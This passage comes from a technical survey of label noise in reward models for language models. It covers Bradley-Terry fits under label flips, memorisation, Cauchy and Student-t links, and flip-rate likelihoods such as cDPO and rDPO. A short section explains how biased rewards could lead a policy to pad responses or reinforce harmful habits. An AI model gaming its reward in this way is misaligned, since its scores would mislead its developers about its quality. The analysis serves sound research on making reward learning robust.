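| A | 4 | 2.05 | 2.43 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.55 | 2.17 |
| D | 1.75 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of comparisons for all four pairs, but A overtakes B once the A–B pair has only about a quarter as many comparisons as each of the others. Pukdee and colleagues show why: the Bradley-Terry loss weights the misfit on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data, so whoever chooses the pairs also influences the fitted rewards.

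If annotators compare every possible pair equally often, uniform flips can't reverse a ranking. In that design, a Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by their total number of wins. Even with the flips, a better response beats each rival more often than a worse one does, so it has more wins.

This protection disappears when some pairs are harder to judge than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies each true reward difference by an attention factor, which is small when annotators tend to miss the difference between the two responses. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and B's advantage over C is easy to see, but A's advantages over both are subtle. The observed log-odds might be 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. Most annotators prefer the better response in every pair, and all pairs are compared equally often, yet B wins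 more often overall and the fit ranks it first. If the attention factor were the same for all pairs, the fit would only rescale the rewards. Uniform flips are a mild case of unequal factors, since the share of the true difference that remains depends on the size of that difference.

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. After filtering, the data contained about 15,000 votes on 74 pairs of models. No single score per model could explain the votes (p = 0.008), but the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes come from many people and cover many prompts, so differences in taste could produce the same pattern. These votes therefore give little reason to expect frequent reversals in practice, at least when many comparisons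 connect the items.

### When does a linear reward keep its direction?

Reward models usually score responses that annotators never compared, so the fit has to generalise from features. In a linear model, the direction of θ (the relative weights of the features) matters most. Uniform flips always shrink the weights, but under certain conditions they do not change the direction.

The result goes back to David Brillinger's work on least squares in 1977 and 1982. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended it to a broad class of fits that includes logistic regression. The true link can take almost any form, as long as the outcome depends on the features only through θ·z. Uniform flips satisfy this condition because the choice probability is G(θ·z) with G(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(t). Flips that occur more often on close pairs also satisfy it if the flip rate depends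 only on how close the pair is in true reward.

The other condition concerns the features. Write t for θ·z. The average of z among pairs with the same t must be proportional to t, which is true if z is Gaussian with mean zero. The proof is short. The logistic fit looks for weights w at which the average gradient is zero:

E[(G(t) − σ(w·z))z] = 0.

Try w = cθ for some number c. The bracket then depends only on t, so z can be replaced by its average at each t, which is some fixed vector v times t. The left side becomes

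v · E[(G(t) − σ(ct))t].

The expectation is positive at c = 0 and negative for very large c, so some c in between makes it zero. Because the loss is convex, cθ is the fit. If the flip rate is 10% and the true differences have a standard deviation of 2, c is about 0.64, so every weight shrinks by about 36% and the ratios between weights stay the same. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves the corresponding result for least squares.

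Real features are rarely Gaussian. Many are yes-or-no properties, such as whether a response contains a refusal, and a few very long responses can dominate the differences in length. Duan and Li (1991) explain in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* that without the condition on features, least squares can estimate the wrong direction even with unlimited data. They also derive a limit on how wrong it can be, so roughly Gaussian features should cause only a modest error.

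Flips that depend on the features break the other condition, and the fit can then give weight to an irrelevant feature even when the features are perfectly Gaussian. Suppose the true reward depends only on quality, with a weight of 1. Differences in quality have a standard deviation of 2, and differences in length are independent of them. In 10% of records, a careless annotator picks the longer response. The fit then gives quality a weight of about 0.80 and each standard deviation of length a weight of about 0.23, although length has no value. These are the values in the limit of unlimited data, so a larger dataset would reduce the random variation in the length weight but not its bias.

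### Large networks can memorise wrong labels

The analysis so far assumes that the reward model can't fit each record separately, but a large network can. Most datasets contain one label per pair, so a network with enough capacity can score every labeled winner above its rival, even when the label is wrong. The training loss then approaches zero, the ceiling of 2.20 no longer applies to the training pairs, and the learned reward reproduces the wrong labels.

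The pulls suggest when this happens. At the start of training, every margin is about 0 and every record has a pull of 1/2, so with a 10% flip rate the wrong labels supply 10% of the total pull. If the network then learns a general rule that gives the truly better response an advantage of 3 in every pair, correct labels have a pull of 0.05 and wrong ones 0.95, so the wrong 10% supply about 69% of the total. The two sides balance at an advantage of 2.20, the same ceiling as before. A simple model stops there, but a large network can keep reducing the loss by learning details that identify the mislabeled records. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes a similar argument for feature-dependent errors, that the wrong label dominates the gradient where an error is very likely.

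Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation by training the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset and comparing the probability it gave to each recorded choice when that record was in the training data and when it wasn't. Much of the memorisation concerned pairs with large differences in the users' ratings. The models fitted these pairs very well when trained on them, but otherwise predicted them little better than other pairs.

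One of Verhoeven and colleagues' datasets, PRISM, has responses from 21 language models. The reward models learned which language models people usually prefer, and memorised the records in which the usual favourite lost. Label flips would often produce such records, but so would sincere exceptions, and Verhoeven and colleagues don't separate the two.

Developers often limit memorisation by training for a short time. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes how the performance of reward models collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Cohere therefore used a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples, followed by a stage with about 350,000 better ones. But repeated passes don't always ruin a reward model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained for five passes on HelpSteer2 with half of its labels replaced at random (a flip rate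 of roughly 25%) still scored 0.76 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Training on clean labels gave 0.84, and training on entirely random ones gave 0.53. The model used a loss for graded preferences rather than the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the size of the dataset may also matter.

Theory gives a good reason to stop early when flips are random. In a linear model that starts from zero weights, all pulls are equal at the first step, so the step is proportional to the average of z. Uniform flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ε and leave its direction unchanged, whatever the distribution of the features. Im and Li extend this kind of argument to a limited number of training steps. In their model, the prompts' representations form two clusters, each with its own preferred response. If training stops while the loss is still a sizeable fraction of its starting value, the error rate on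 new prompts stays close to zero up to a certain flip rate. That flip rate approaches 50% as the number of records n grows, with the gap shrinking roughly as √(log n/n). Clusters that overlap more need more data. The guarantee covers a choice between two fixed responses, which is much simpler than comparing two essays.

Developers usually decide when to stop training by testing the model on held-out labels, which also contain errors. This still works with uniform flips, because a reward model that is right on a share a of the held-out pairs will agree with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)a of their labels, so the model that agrees most often is also the most accurate. When errors depend on features, sharing the annotators' bias raises a model's score. Early stopping is also a weaker defence in that case. In the length example above, the weight on length starts to grow at the first step, because the bias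 runs through the whole dataset and the network can learn it without memorising anything.

### What distorted rewards do to a policy

A policy is the language model that developers train to earn a high reward. If training penalizes departures from the reference model with weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. If wrong labels shrank every reward difference by the same factor, the developer could reduce β by that factor and still get the intended policy.

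Uniform flips shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones, so no single value of β can correct for them. Suppose a good and a terrible response differ by 4 units and are equally likely under the reference model. With β = 1 and the true rewards, the policy gives the terrible response 1.8% of the time. With the fitted difference of 2.05, it does so 11.4% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators' recorded choices favoured it. Reducing β to 0.51 brings the figure back to 1.8%, but it also makes a true difference of 1 act like a difference of about 1.5, so the policy becomes too sensitive to minor improvements.

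DPO has the same problem, and the shrunken differences go straight into the policy's probabilities, so there is no separate reward model to inspect or rescale. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) also notes that DPO's margins keep growing as training makes the policy more decisive, so the pull of the records the policy contradicts gets closer and closer to the maximum.

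Shrinkage can also slow learning because it reduces the variance of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues cite findings that language models learn more effectively from high-variance rewards.

The ceiling on learned differences matters most when failures are rare but severe. Suppose a new habit improves 90% of a model's answers by 1 unit and makes the other 10% worse by 10 units. The average change is −0.1, so the habit does harm. A reward model that learned these differences from comparisons with a 10% flip rate scores each improvement as +0.78 and each failure as only −2.20. The average change in reward is then +0.48, so training will reinforce the habit.

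A false weight on a feature is also dangerous because the policy can push that feature beyond its range in the training data. With the weights from the length example, lengthening a response by four standard deviations raises the fitted reward as much as improving its quality by 1.2 units. Padding is much easier than improving quality, so a policy strongly optimized for reward is likely to learn to pad.

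## Does a heavier-tailed link such as the Cauchy help?

A heavy-tailed link makes a reward model less sensitive to a few gross errors, because it gives the choice of a much lower-reward response a low probability rather than a near-zero one. In simulations, the Cauchy link predicts choices better than a thin-tailed link when the choice noise has heavy tails, and worse when the noise has thin tails. Its main drawback is that it turns near-unanimous choices into enormous reward differences, which can distort a policy trained on those rewards.

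### From Cauchy noise to the Cauchy link

The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped peak and tails so long that its mean and variance don't exist. To get a link from it, suppose that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus independent Cauchy noise of scale c. The characteristic function of this noise (its Fourier transform) is e^(−c|t|). For the difference between two independent noises, the characteristic functions multiply to e^(−2c|t|), which belongs to a Cauchy distribution of scale 2c. The first response wins if this noise difference is smaller than the reward difference Δ, so

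P(first chosen) = 1/2 + arctan(Δ/s)/π, with s = 2c.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, derive the same formula for learning numerical values from comparisons. Statisticians call this formula the cauchit link. Koenker and Yoon (2006), in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, find it attractive for data with a few observations where the model is almost certain of the outcome but wrong, perhaps because someone recorded it incorrectly.

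### The pull of a surprising label

The loss is again the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the label. When the signed margin m is very negative, that probability is about s/(π|m|), so the loss is about log(π|m|/s). This grows only logarithmically in |m|, and its slope has magnitude of about 1/|m|.

Setting the Cauchy link's scale to s = 4/π allows a fair comparison with the logistic link, because both curves then have the same slope at zero and give similar probabilities when two responses are nearly equal. At a margin of −10, the loss on a label is 3.2 under the Cauchy link and 10.0 under the logistic. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.10 under the Cauchy link and 1.00 under the logistic.

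The Cauchy pull is strongest, at 0.57, when the margin is about −0.5, so the most influential labels are those that mildly contradict the model. At more negative margins the pull falls back towards zero, a property that statisticians call redescending. As a result, one wrong label at a fitted difference of 5 cancels about 12 correct ones, compared with 148 under the logistic link.

A weak pull also slows the model's recovery from its own mistakes. If early training has given a bad response a reward 10 units above a good one, the correct label pulls with a strength of only 0.10. The loss also isn't convex, because the pull rises and then falls, so even a linear reward model may settle on different weights from different starting points. Neural network training already has this problem.

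### Student-t links between the Cauchy and the probit

The Cauchy distribution is the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom (ν = 1). As ν grows, the Student-t approaches the Gaussian noise behind the probit link. *Robit Regression* (Liu, 2002) uses the whole Student-t family as links for yes/no data. Koenker and Yoon call the same family the Gosset link, after William Gosset, who published as "Student".

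The logistic link sits close to one member of the family. Liu found that a Student-t curve with seven degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.5484 stays within about 0.0006 of the logistic curve. The two still differ in the far tails, where a tiny difference in probability makes a large difference in pull:

| Signed margin | Logistic pull | Student-t pull, ν = 7 | Cauchy pull, s = 4/π |
|---|---|---|---|
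| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| −20 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

A developer who wants only mild protection could use seven degrees of freedom (ν = 7), which leaves the predictions for ordinary pairs almost unchanged. For any finite ν, the error rate at large differences falls in proportion to 1/Δ^ν, and the pull approaches ν/|m|.

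Liu argues that the Student-t links keep a record's effect on the weights of a linear model bounded, because the pull shrinks as fast as the margin grows. The product of pull and margin approaches ν in size (the manuscript prints ν + 1, but the ratio works out at ν). This only reduces the influence of outliers whose labels the model gives a low probability. If one response is far longer than the other and also has far more citations, their effects on the margin can cancel and leave it near zero. The record then has a pull of about a half, however large its feature differences are.

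In Liu's data example, the result was less sensitive to two influential observations under a Cauchy link than under a probit link. The data are 39 observations from a 1947 analysis of whether blood vessels in the skin constricted after a person breathed in a certain volume of air at a certain rate. Liu estimated the probability that the rate had a larger weight than the volume. Removing the two most influential observations raised this probability from 0.68 to 0.99 under the probit link, but only from 0.91 to 0.96 under the Cauchy link.

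The same example shows that the degrees of freedom can be hard to estimate. The log-likelihood rose from −14.65 at seven degrees of freedom to −12.55 at one, and kept rising until the calculation became unstable at about 0.11, where it was −10.62. At 0.11 degrees of freedom, a tenfold increase in the difference lowers the error rate by only about 22% in the far tail, so the curve is hard to distinguish from one with a constant flip rate. A straight line separated the positive observations from the negative ones with three exceptions, so the data looked more like a clean rule plus a few errors than like Cauchy noise.

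### What the wrong link costs

Koenker and Yoon simulated yes/no data from Student-t noise with one, two and six degrees of freedom. Each dataset had 500 observations and a single Gaussian feature with a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 1. They fitted each link to 500 such datasets and measured the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities, here in percentage points:

| Degrees of freedom of the true noise | Probit | Cauchy | Student-t with ν estimated |
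|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cauchy) | 6.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Assuming thin tails when the noise was Cauchy added 4.9 points to the error, and assuming Cauchy tails when the noise was close to Gaussian added 2.0. Estimating ν from the data added little error in any of the three cases.

This comparison omits the logistic link, whose tails are heavier than the probit's, but another of their simulations includes it. When the data were logistic, the logistic link had an average error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for a more flexible family that estimates tail weight and skewness. When the true error rate fell as 1/Δ⁴, as it does under a t link with four degrees of freedom, the average errors were 2.0 and 1.9. With 1,000 observations instead of 500, those errors fell to 1.7 and 1.3. So when tails are moderately heavy, the logistic link does nearly as well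 in small samples, but the advantage of a better link grows with the sample size.

In *Parametric links for binary choice models*, the published version of this work, Koenker and Yoon (2009) warn that a wrong link can cause serious bias where accurate probabilities are critical. Their real-data example is participation in a job training programme. In the 2006 manuscript, they rejected the logistic link at the 1% level in four of six analyses, but the better-fitting curves were skewed as well as heavy-tailed. Skewness should matter much less for preference pairs, since swapping the two responses should swap their probabilities.

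A link can also change the ranking of responses. In the earlier example where a flip rate of 10% made the logistic fit rank B above A, a standard Cauchy link (s = 1) restores the right order. But it creates a reversal of its own in a similar example with clean logistic labels:

| True rewards | Flip rate | Logistic fit | Cauchy fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4, B = 3.5 | 10% | A = 2.05, B = 2.55 | A = 2.66, B = 2.44 |
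| A = 3.5, B = 4 | 0% | A = 3.5, B = 4 | A = 10.8, B = 5.1 |

In both examples, C has a reward of 0 and D's reward is halfway between B's and C's. Annotators compare A with C directly, but B and C are connected only through comparisons with D. On clean labels, the Cauchy link exaggerates the one large reward gap between A and C far more than the two smaller gaps between B and C.

### Can data tell the links apart?

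The links make different predictions for pairs with large reward differences. As the difference grows from 5 to 10, the worse response's predicted win rate falls from 0.7% to 0.005% under the logistic link, from 6.3% to 3.2% under the standard Cauchy, and from 5.6% to 5.0% under a logistic link with 5% of labels flipped.

Nobody observes the reward differences, but a chain of comparisons gets around this. Suppose that annotators compare four responses, each better than the next by the same amount, and that the worse of two neighbours wins 10.2% of the time. Each model then predicts how often the worse response wins when annotators compare responses further apart in the chain:

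| Steps apart | Logistic | Cauchy | Logistic with 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

A few hundred votes on a pair two steps apart would show that the plain logistic is wrong, since 300 votes would contain about 16 errors instead of the 4 it predicts. Separating Cauchy noise from flips would take about 2,000 votes on a pair three steps apart, which would contain roughly 70 errors under one model and 100 under the other. Few preference datasets have close to that many votes on a single pair. Even the filtered Chatbot Arena data that Xing analysed have only about 200 votes for each pair of language models.

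Koenker and Yoon's simulations suggest similar limits. When the true noise was Cauchy, a likelihood-ratio test on 500 observations ruled out six degrees of freedom 93% of the time but two only 46% of the time. With 1,000 observations, the figures rose to 100% and 78%. Tails only moderately heavier than logistic were harder to detect. When the error rate fell as 1/Δ⁴, the test rejected the logistic link in 26% of datasets with 500 observations and 49% of those with 1,000.

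These conditions were also favourable, with one known feature and about a third of the observations more than 5 units from a toss-up. Preference datasets are much larger, but a neural network is far more flexible. If it can give every pair its own reward difference, it can reproduce the same choice probabilities under either link, so both fit the data equally well. Their fit can differ only where the network has to use the same rewards or features for several pairs.

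Even if a heavy-tailed link fitted clearly better, that wouldn't prove that annotators' noise is heavy-tailed. Koenker and Yoon fitted several links to data on whether factory workers quit within six months. The Akaike information criterion, for which lower is better, was 746.7 for the logistic link, 736.9 for the Cauchy and 732.4 for a Student-t link with an estimated 0.43 degrees of freedom. But the quit dates were generated for a class exercise from a survival model without any Student-t noise, and the heavy-tailed link fitted best because its shape happened to suit the data.

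Lapses in psychophysics experiments are a reason to expect the error rate to level off at a floor, as in the flip model, rather than keep falling. But either curve may fit well enough over the limited range of reward differences in a real dataset.

### Extreme rewards become much larger

If the better response wins 99% of comparisons, the logistic link implies a reward difference of 4.6 and the standard Cauchy link a difference of 31.8. This is right if the noise really is Cauchy, because a difference that large is then necessary to make errors so rare. If the noise is logistic, it is a severe exaggeration. The table shows what each link would infer from unlimited votes when the other one is true:

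| True difference | Cauchy fit to logistic choices | Logistic fit to Cauchy choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 47.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | about 7,000 | 3.4 |

When the model already agrees with a label by a margin of 10, the label's pull is still 0.004 under the matched Cauchy link, about 90 times its pull under the logistic. Training with the Cauchy link therefore keeps widening gaps that a logistic fit would barely change. Short training and penalties on large weights would limit this effect, so a real reward model is unlikely to reach 7,000.

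The large Cauchy differences are also unreliable. Changing one vote in a hundred can lower the win rate from 99% to 98%, which halves the Cauchy difference from 31.8 to 15.9 but reduces the logistic difference only from 4.6 to 3.9.

This matters mainly because developers train policies on the scores instead of only ranking responses with them, and the policy's odds between two responses grow exponentially with the reward difference. Suppose a developer chooses the penalty weight β so that training triples the odds of a response that wins 75% of comparisons. For a response that wins 99%, training then multiplies the odds by 99 under the logistic link and by about 10¹⁵ under the Cauchy. Under the Cauchy, the policy would almost never produce the other response, even if the reference model strongly favoured it.

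Stretching can also make the fit more accurate. In the earlier example of a harmful habit, each failure was really 10 times as large as the typical improvement, but a logistic fit with 10% flips reduced that ratio to 2.8. A Cauchy link gives 4.7, which is closer to the truth, but the reward model would still score the habit as an improvement on average. The Cauchy link also has a ceiling under uniform flips. At a 10% flip rate, it is 3.1, compared with 2.2 for the logistic link.

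A developer could avoid the stretching by converting each score into a probability of beating some reference response before training the policy. Those probabilities can't exceed 1, so one extreme score can't dominate, but they shrink the difference between a bad response and a disastrous one. This doesn't work for DPO, which has no intermediate score to convert. With β = 0.1, a margin of 31.8 means the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of e³¹⁸ relative to the reference model.

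### Other links in preference learning

A few preference-learning studies have compared or replaced the usual link, mostly outside language modelling. In *POLAR*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) present a toolbox that uses people's choices between settings to tune robots, including walking robots and exoskeletons. They found that the logistic link performed better than the Gaussian (probit) link, which they attribute to the logistic's heavier tails. This supports choosing the logistic over the probit, but it isn't direct evidence about links with even heavier tails, such as the Cauchy.

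Zhang and colleagues also compared the Gaussian and logistic links on numerical datasets, by generating pairwise choices from known values and trying to recover those values from the choices. The Gaussian link had a lower error on all six of their main datasets, with both linear models and boosted decision trees. In additional tests, however, it sometimes did far worse. On one housing dataset with target values between 0 and 50, a linear model had an error variance of about 1.5 million with the Gaussian link and 23 with the logistic. Zhang and colleagues suspect that heavy-tailed target values were responsible, which would fit with the Gaussian link putting no limit on how much a single comparison can influence the fit.

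The results are weaker evidence about ranking, because the error measure ignored a constant shift in the predictions but penalized a wrong scale, so a model with a perfect ordering could still score badly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Cauchy link's fat tails could make learning more robust, but they tested only the Gaussian and logistic links.

Another approach is to learn the link from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts from a link such as the logistic and alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the players' strengths while the link stays fixed. The second keeps the strengths fixed, sorts the pairs by their difference in strength, and fits the win rates with a curve that never falls as the difference grows. If three successive pairs have win rates of 70%, 85% and 80%, for instance, the method replaces the last two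 with their average, 82.5%. The training error never increases from one round to the next.

Yamasaki reports that the method could improve predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results. It needs no assumption about whether errors keep falling or reach a floor, but it can't be used to determine what happens beyond the data, because the curve stays flat past the largest fitted difference. It can also assign zero probability to an upset, which makes the usual log loss infinite if that upset occurs in new data. A single careless label on an easy pair could cause this in a preference dataset, so the learned curve would need a minimum error rate.

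All these links assume that the chance of an error depends only on the difference in reward. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe people whose priorities can conflict, such as saving the most lives and protecting their own family. Someone torn between two strong priorities may answer arbitrarily, while someone with the same overall difference in score but no conflict may answer firmly. In their simulations, a learner that ignored these conflicts lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others. A heavier-tailed link can't represent this pattern, because it gives both people the same error rate. For the same reason, it can't represent annotators who favour long responses.

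Changing the link in a reward model takes about one line of code, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* offers a general framework that allows noise distributions other than the logistic. Yet there appears to be no published comparison of the Cauchy or Student-t link with the logistic on language-model preference data, though this is based on only a brief search. Accuracy on held-out pairs wouldn't be enough to compare the links, because a reward model can order responses correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them. Researchers would also need to train policies on the scores and compare the policies' responses.

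## How can label flips be built into the likelihood?

A reward model can allow for label flips by including a flip rate in its likelihood, which gives every recorded choice at least a small probability. Labels that strongly contradict the model then have almost no effect on the fit. When flips are random and the assumed rate is right, including the rate also corrects the shrinkage that flips cause in a logistic fit. The right rate is hard to determine because, on any one pair, frequent flips can produce the same choices as a small difference in reward.

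### A loss with a ceiling

Under the constant flip rate described earlier, the label on a record with signed margin m has probability

q(m) = (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m),

and the loss is −log q(m). Because q never falls below ε, the loss never exceeds −log ε. With a flip rate of 10% the ceiling is 2.30, which the ordinary logistic loss already passes at a margin of −2.2.

Differentiating the loss gives the pull,

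(1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m)/q(m).

At very negative margins, the pull is close to e^m(1 − 2ε)/ε, so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the margin falls by another unit. The pull is strongest at m = −½ log[(1 − ε)/ε]. For a flip rate of 10%, it peaks at 0.50, at a margin of −1.1. Like the Cauchy link, this likelihood is redescending, but its pull falls exponentially instead of as 1/|m|. One wrong label at a fitted difference of 5 cancels about 8.5 correct ones, compared with 12 under the matched Cauchy link and 148 under the logistic.

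In the earlier example of four responses, a 10% flip rate made the logistic fit rank B above A. Fitting a likelihood with ε = 0.1 to the same choice frequencies recovers all four true rewards, because it inverts the formula that produced those frequencies.

The correction makes the estimated reward difference less precise. At a true difference of 4, the better response wins 88.6% of the recorded votes, close to the maximum of 90%, so a small error in that percentage produces a large error in the estimate. Matching the precision of clean labels takes about nine times as many votes. With 100 votes, the recorded win rate reaches 90% or more in about 40% of samples, and the best-fitting difference is then infinite. In practice, a penalty on large rewards or early stopping is needed to keep it finite.

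The loss isn't convex either, so the starting point matters. If early training scores a bad response 10 units above a good one, the correct label produces a gradient of only 0.0004 on the score gap, compared with 0.10 under the Cauchy link.

### From misrecorded data to a 10% chance of guessing

The idea is much older than reward models. Copas (1988), in *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data*, proposed a model for yes/no data in which a few responses are recorded wrongly. The alternatives at the time were resistant fits, which discount observations that the model fits badly. Copas noted that these fits produce larger coefficients than maximum likelihood and need a correction to shrink them. The coefficients are larger because, under a logistic model, some genuine choices are surprising, and a fit that discounts them overstates how decisive people are.

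Carroll and Pederson (1993), in *On Robustness in the Logistic Regression Model*, found that the bias-corrected version of the estimate that Copas recommended is inconsistent if the ordinary logistic model is true. That means it settles on the wrong coefficients even with unlimited data. An assumed flip rate can cause this even for a single pair. Suppose nobody ever flips a label, but the fit assumes ε = 0.1. The fit then estimates a true difference of 1 as 1.32, a difference of 2 as 3.71, and any difference of 2.20 or more as infinite.

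Their modification is consistent when there are no flips. It belongs to the Mallows class of estimators, which weight each observation by its features, not its outcome. When annotators compare the same pair repeatedly, such a weight discounts right and wrong labels equally, so a fit to that pair alone would match the ordinary logistic fit, including its shrinkage. The weighting protects against flips by reducing the influence of extreme pairs on coefficients they share with other pairs. A developer who fears a few gross errors might prefer this method, while one with good evidence of a steady flip rate would do better with the full likelihood.

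Christiano and colleagues (2017) brought the floor into reward modelling in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where people compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, on the grounds that people have a constant probability of error that doesn't vanish when the difference in reward is extreme. If λ is the chance of a random answer, the label has probability

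(1 − λ)σ(m) + λ/2,

which is q(m) with ε = λ/2, as in the earlier example of annotators who toss a coin. The assumption is therefore equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. It caps the loss at 3.00, and the fit can explain recorded odds of up to 19 to 1 with finite rewards.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two variants of DPO also use a single ε, but they change the loss in other ways. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss −log σ(m). Mitchell (2023), in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences & relationship to IPO*, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO), which mixes the losses for the label and its reverse:

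(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

This is label smoothing, a standard technique from classification. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse loss instead and rescale. Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), minimises

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, both formulas simplify. The cDPO loss equals ℓ(m) + εm, and the rDPO loss equals ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). So cDPO adds a constant push against the recorded label and rDPO adds a constant push in its favour. The table compares the pulls at ε = 0.1, with a negative value for a push against the label:

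| Signed margin | Logistic | Flip likelihood | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

Only the flip likelihood discounts surprising labels. Under cDPO, their pull approaches 1 − ε, which is only slightly less than in ordinary DPO. cDPO does limit confidence, because the pull reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, at a margin of 2.20 for ε = 0.1. Training therefore doesn't push the margin of a memorised wrong label past that point, whereas in a large network the margin could otherwise grow towards infinity.

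On a pair that annotators compare many times, smoothing acts like a second round of flips rather than undoing the first. If the true difference is 4 and 10% of labels flip, ordinary DPO settles at a difference of 2.05 and cDPO at 1.44.

The rDPO loss does recover the true difference of 4. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels, since

(1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) + ε · [(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m).

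Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies with d parameters trained on n records, the shortfall from the best policy is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. This bound is 1.25 times as large as with clean labels when the flip rate is 10%, and 5 times as large when it is 40%.

That guarantee holds on average over random flips, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. On a single record, the rDPO loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows. The size of its gradient with respect to the margin never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 in the table. rDPO therefore pushes a network with enough capacity to fit individual records more strongly towards memorising wrong labels than ordinary DPO does.

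### What can reveal the flip rate?

Suppose the better response in a pair wins 88.6% of recorded choices. A difference of 4 with 10% flips, 2.56 with 5% flips, or 2.05 with no flips would each produce this percentage. More votes on that pair would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the three.

Comparisons among three responses can separate the flip rate from the reward differences, because the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose A beats B in 86.2% of choices, B beats C in 86.2%, and A beats C in 89.8%. Assuming no flips, the first two differences are 1.83 each and sum to 3.67, but the direct comparison of A and C gives 2.18. Assuming 5% flips, the sum is 4.45 and the direct comparison gives 2.79. At 10%, the first two differences are 3 each and the direct comparison gives 6, so the three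 percentages are consistent. A reward model can separate the two in a similar way across thousands of prompts, as long as it has to fit many pairs with the same features.

Developers can also plant pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct reply against gibberish. On these pairs, σ(m) is almost 1, so the error rate is about ε. If annotators get 15 of 300 such pairs wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 points. This estimate may not apply to ordinary pairs, because someone who would never miss gibberish can easily lose track of the arguments in two long essays.

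Repeated labels help estimate the flip rate ε if they cover many pairs, some of them easy. No pair's true recorded win rate can exceed 1 − ε, and the easiest pairs should cluster just below that ceiling. In HelpSteer3, no annotator dissented when the others had more than a weak preference. If those pairs were easy, the flip rate in the published labels is probably below 0.1%.

The choices alone can't distinguish ε from 1 − ε unless the right answer is known for some pairs, such as planted ones. Reversing every reward and replacing ε with 1 − ε leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a dataset with 10% flips looks exactly like one with 90% flips and opposite preferences. The usual solution is to assume that most labels are right, or ε < 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the labels carry no information about preferences.

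*Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) estimates the share of contaminated data, ε, without modelling the contamination itself. It scales the clean model down to a share 1 − ε of the data and fits ε. For one version of the loss, the estimate at the true parameters approaches ε(1 − ρ/C), where C measures how typical clean observations are under the model and ρ how typical the outliers are. The estimate is accurate if outliers land where the model assigns almost no probability. But a preference label has only two possible values, so on a close pair a flipped label is nearly as probable under the model as the correct one. With the same tuning constant as in the study below (γ = 0.3), the formula gives about 95% of the true flip rate at a reward difference of 10, 55% at a difference of 3, and 13% at a difference of 1.

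### Estimating the rate on held-out comparisons

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida et al., 2026) combines a related loss with an explicit flip rate. Researchers in materials science and physics compared pairs of crystals and chose the one whose electronic structure had the flatter band, a feature associated with unusual magnetism and superconductivity. A neural network learns a reward from 3,504 training votes on 2,953 pairs.

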